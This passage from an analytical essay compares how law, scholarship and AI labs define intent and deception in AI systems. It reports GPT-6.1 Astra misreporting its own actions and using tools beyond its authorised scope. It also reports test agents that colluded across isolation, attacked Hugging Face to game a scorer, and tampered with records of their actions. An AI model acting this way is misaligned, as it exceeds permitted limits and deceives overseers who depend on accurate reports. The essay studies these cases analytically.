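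Mukherjee and Chang look for the goal in the reward function, a hard-coded objective, or the fine-tuning data. A reward function designed to get around copyright protections would be direct evidence that its developer specifically intended infringement. A goal like "maximize user engagement at all costs", which foreseeably leads to harmful content, might instead be evidence of recklessness or negligence. The recommender's developers would probably fit this second case.

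This differs from the goal-directedness that researchers measure. The reward function of the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin is good evidence of what its developers wanted but poor evidence of what the agent would do next. A court assigning blame needs to know what the developers wanted, while an engineer trying to prevent an accident needs to know what the agent learned.

The foresight test resembles oblique intent but is much easier to meet, because it depends on what a reasonable developer with the same system would have foreseen. If the system's logs contain a prediction of the harm, the developer can't credibly claim that it was unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang would also count information in the training data. That seems too broad, because a language model's training data describe almost every way of hurting people, so almost any harm would count as foreseeable. Mukherjee and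 Chang leave the limits to the courts.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to decide how closely to supervise a system before anything goes wrong. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives it a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, meaning that it pursues a stable objective;
- foresight of later consequences;
- volition, meaning that it starts things without instructions;
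- temporal commitment, meaning that it keeps to a plan despite interruptions;
- coherence between its means and its ends.

The average determines a system's level. Level 3 requires at least 3.0, and level 4, the highest, requires at least 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari give about 3.0 to a hypothetical system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer, and they suggest that the lawyer should have to approve key clauses.

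The score doesn't show whether a system intended any particular outcome. The contract system would be at level 3 whether it added a bad clause by mistake or to cheat the client. Because the score is an average, a system can also reach level 3 without any stable objective. If it scores 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else, it averages 3.2. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has validated the test and that they don't yet know how reliably people would score it. They also suggest choosing safeguards by looking at the separate dimensions, which would help with the averaging problem.

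Both proposals could discourage developers from building systems that detect risks. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest limiting how far ahead a system plans as one way to reduce its foresight. Under Mukherjee and Chang's approach, a system that predicts less leaves less evidence against its developer, though they would partly address this by also counting missing safeguards against the developer.

None of these sources discusses the false bank headline, but each approach can be applied to it:

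| Approach | What matters | The false bank headline |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | The effect on the user's decision, and the likely harm | Banned, if it is a deceptive technique and the penalty is significant harm |
| Operational Agency | What the developers wanted, what they could have foreseen, and how careful they were | Probably recklessness or negligence |
| Functional Intentionality Test | How far the system plans and acts by itself | Probably a low level, if the recommender only picks headlines |

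### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the model wasn't honest with testers about which actions it had and hadn't performed.

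On this evidence, the working definition of deception was roughly a false report by the model about its own work. A tester can check for that by comparing the report with a record of the model's actions. The report counts as deception even if nobody believes it, whereas the four formal definitions compared on the sale of the flat require the deception to succeed.

The evidence about belief and intent is weaker. A model probably has accurate information about what it has just done, but it could lose track during a long task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as less reliable when explaining what it had done, which could reflect either dishonesty or confusion. The Google DeepMind researchers who studied deception detectors would want evidence that the model deliberately tried to mislead before they called its explanation deceptive.

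Shkolnikov's comparison of self-serving errors with pointless ones could provide that evidence. OpenAI also found that the model acted beyond its authorised scope, for example by using external tools without asking. If the model left these actions out of its reports much more often than it left out permitted ones, concealment would be a better explanation than confusion. The public accounts don't include this comparison. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations and that the Wall Street Journal's report didn't name the evaluations.

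The choice of definition probably didn't affect the decision to shelve the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in how it "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". A user who can't trust that account has a problem whether the model is dishonest or confused. The definition matters more for fixing the model. OpenAI plans to look for the cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget. As with invented references, better incentives may not be enough if the model lacks the information it needs, in this case a record of what it did.

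OpenAI had used a broader measure for GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release. It reported that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Misaligned behaviour covers more than deception, so a model could improve on this measure while becoming worse at reporting its own work.

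### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

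The Decoder had reported that, according to OpenAI, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

The counterfactual test of intent supports Wijk and colleagues' conclusion. If the agents had attacked to get the answers, they should have had no reason to attack once they had them. But they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate, days before the attack. They still wanted to know about the scorer because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. This is an imperfect experiment because an answer obtained by cheating is different from a legitimate solution, but many of the agents were already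 very confident that their tasks had none.

If the agents wanted solutions, OpenAI could have removed their reason to attack by making the solutions useless or unavailable. If they wanted to fool the scorer, removing the impossible tasks would probably have been more effective.

It is less clear whose motive this was. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, so the goal of passing their own task doesn't predict their behaviour well. They often risked less than this suggests, because the agents that recruited them looked for ones with little budget left. Agents that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they believed the group's research would be useful, and they tended to help their "peers". An individual agent's goal may therefore have been to help, while the group's goal was to fool the scorer.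 Which goal we call the motive depends on whether we treat the individual agent or the group as the system.

The investigators also found better evidence of an intention to deceive than any reported about GPT-6.1 Astra. At least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Whenever the investigators saw agents reason about this, the agents aimed to trick the scorer, not humans. About 7% of the records contained successful alterations, and the ones the investigators saw were all small.

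But OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to fool. The scorer couldn't form a false belief about how the agents had obtained their answers, and the agents gained nothing from the attempt. The attempt would not count as deceiving the scorer under any of the four formal definitions. A company that used only those definitions could truthfully report that its agents had not deceived the scorer, even though they had spent days preparing to do so.

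The evidence of purpose comes largely from the agents' written reasoning. This reasoning seems fairly trustworthy because the agents made little effort to disguise it and apparently assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. However, the investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyze it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) noted that they admitted they might not have noticed if the model had lied.

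A court deciding who should pay for the damage might care much less about the agents' motives. Under Mukherjee and Chang's approach, it would examine what OpenAI could have foreseen. Wijk and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Their use of the boards could count against the company if it knew or should have known about it before July.

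### Whether the definitions follow their purposes

Much of this variation comes from the definitions' different purposes. A regulator protecting people's decisions can ignore intent, but someone trying to prevent another attack has to know what the agents were trying to achieve. A court assigning blame needs evidence about the developers, which the other two don't need. Giving all three the same definition would make at least one of them worse at their job, as we would expect if the words cover a cluster of concepts.

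Institutions also choose definitions based on what they can prove. Legislators might leave out intent because it is irrelevant to consumers or because it is hard to prove. OpenAI may compare a model's reports with its actions because both are easy to record. Mukherjee and Chang call goal-directedness a "proxy" for intent, which implies that they would examine intent directly if they could. If institutions used different proxies for the same concept, their definitions would differ in much the same way as if they had different concepts in mind.

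We can partly separate these explanations by asking which definitions people would keep if intent were easy to prove. The EU would probably keep its effects test, since it already applied one to human sellers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, even though courts routinely make findings about human intent. OpenAI would probably want to know more than whether a report was false, because it is already looking for the cause. So the cluster view fits the EU's definition better than OpenAI's.

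Some of the variation looks like plain inconsistency. Krook and the Commission both want to protect users from manipulative AI, but they disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. Many readers who saw GPT-6.1 Astra called deceptive in headlines will think it was trying to mislead people, but the published evidence shows only that its reports were false. OpenAI could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the measure it used for deception, such as the share of tasks in which the model claimed to have done something it hadn't.
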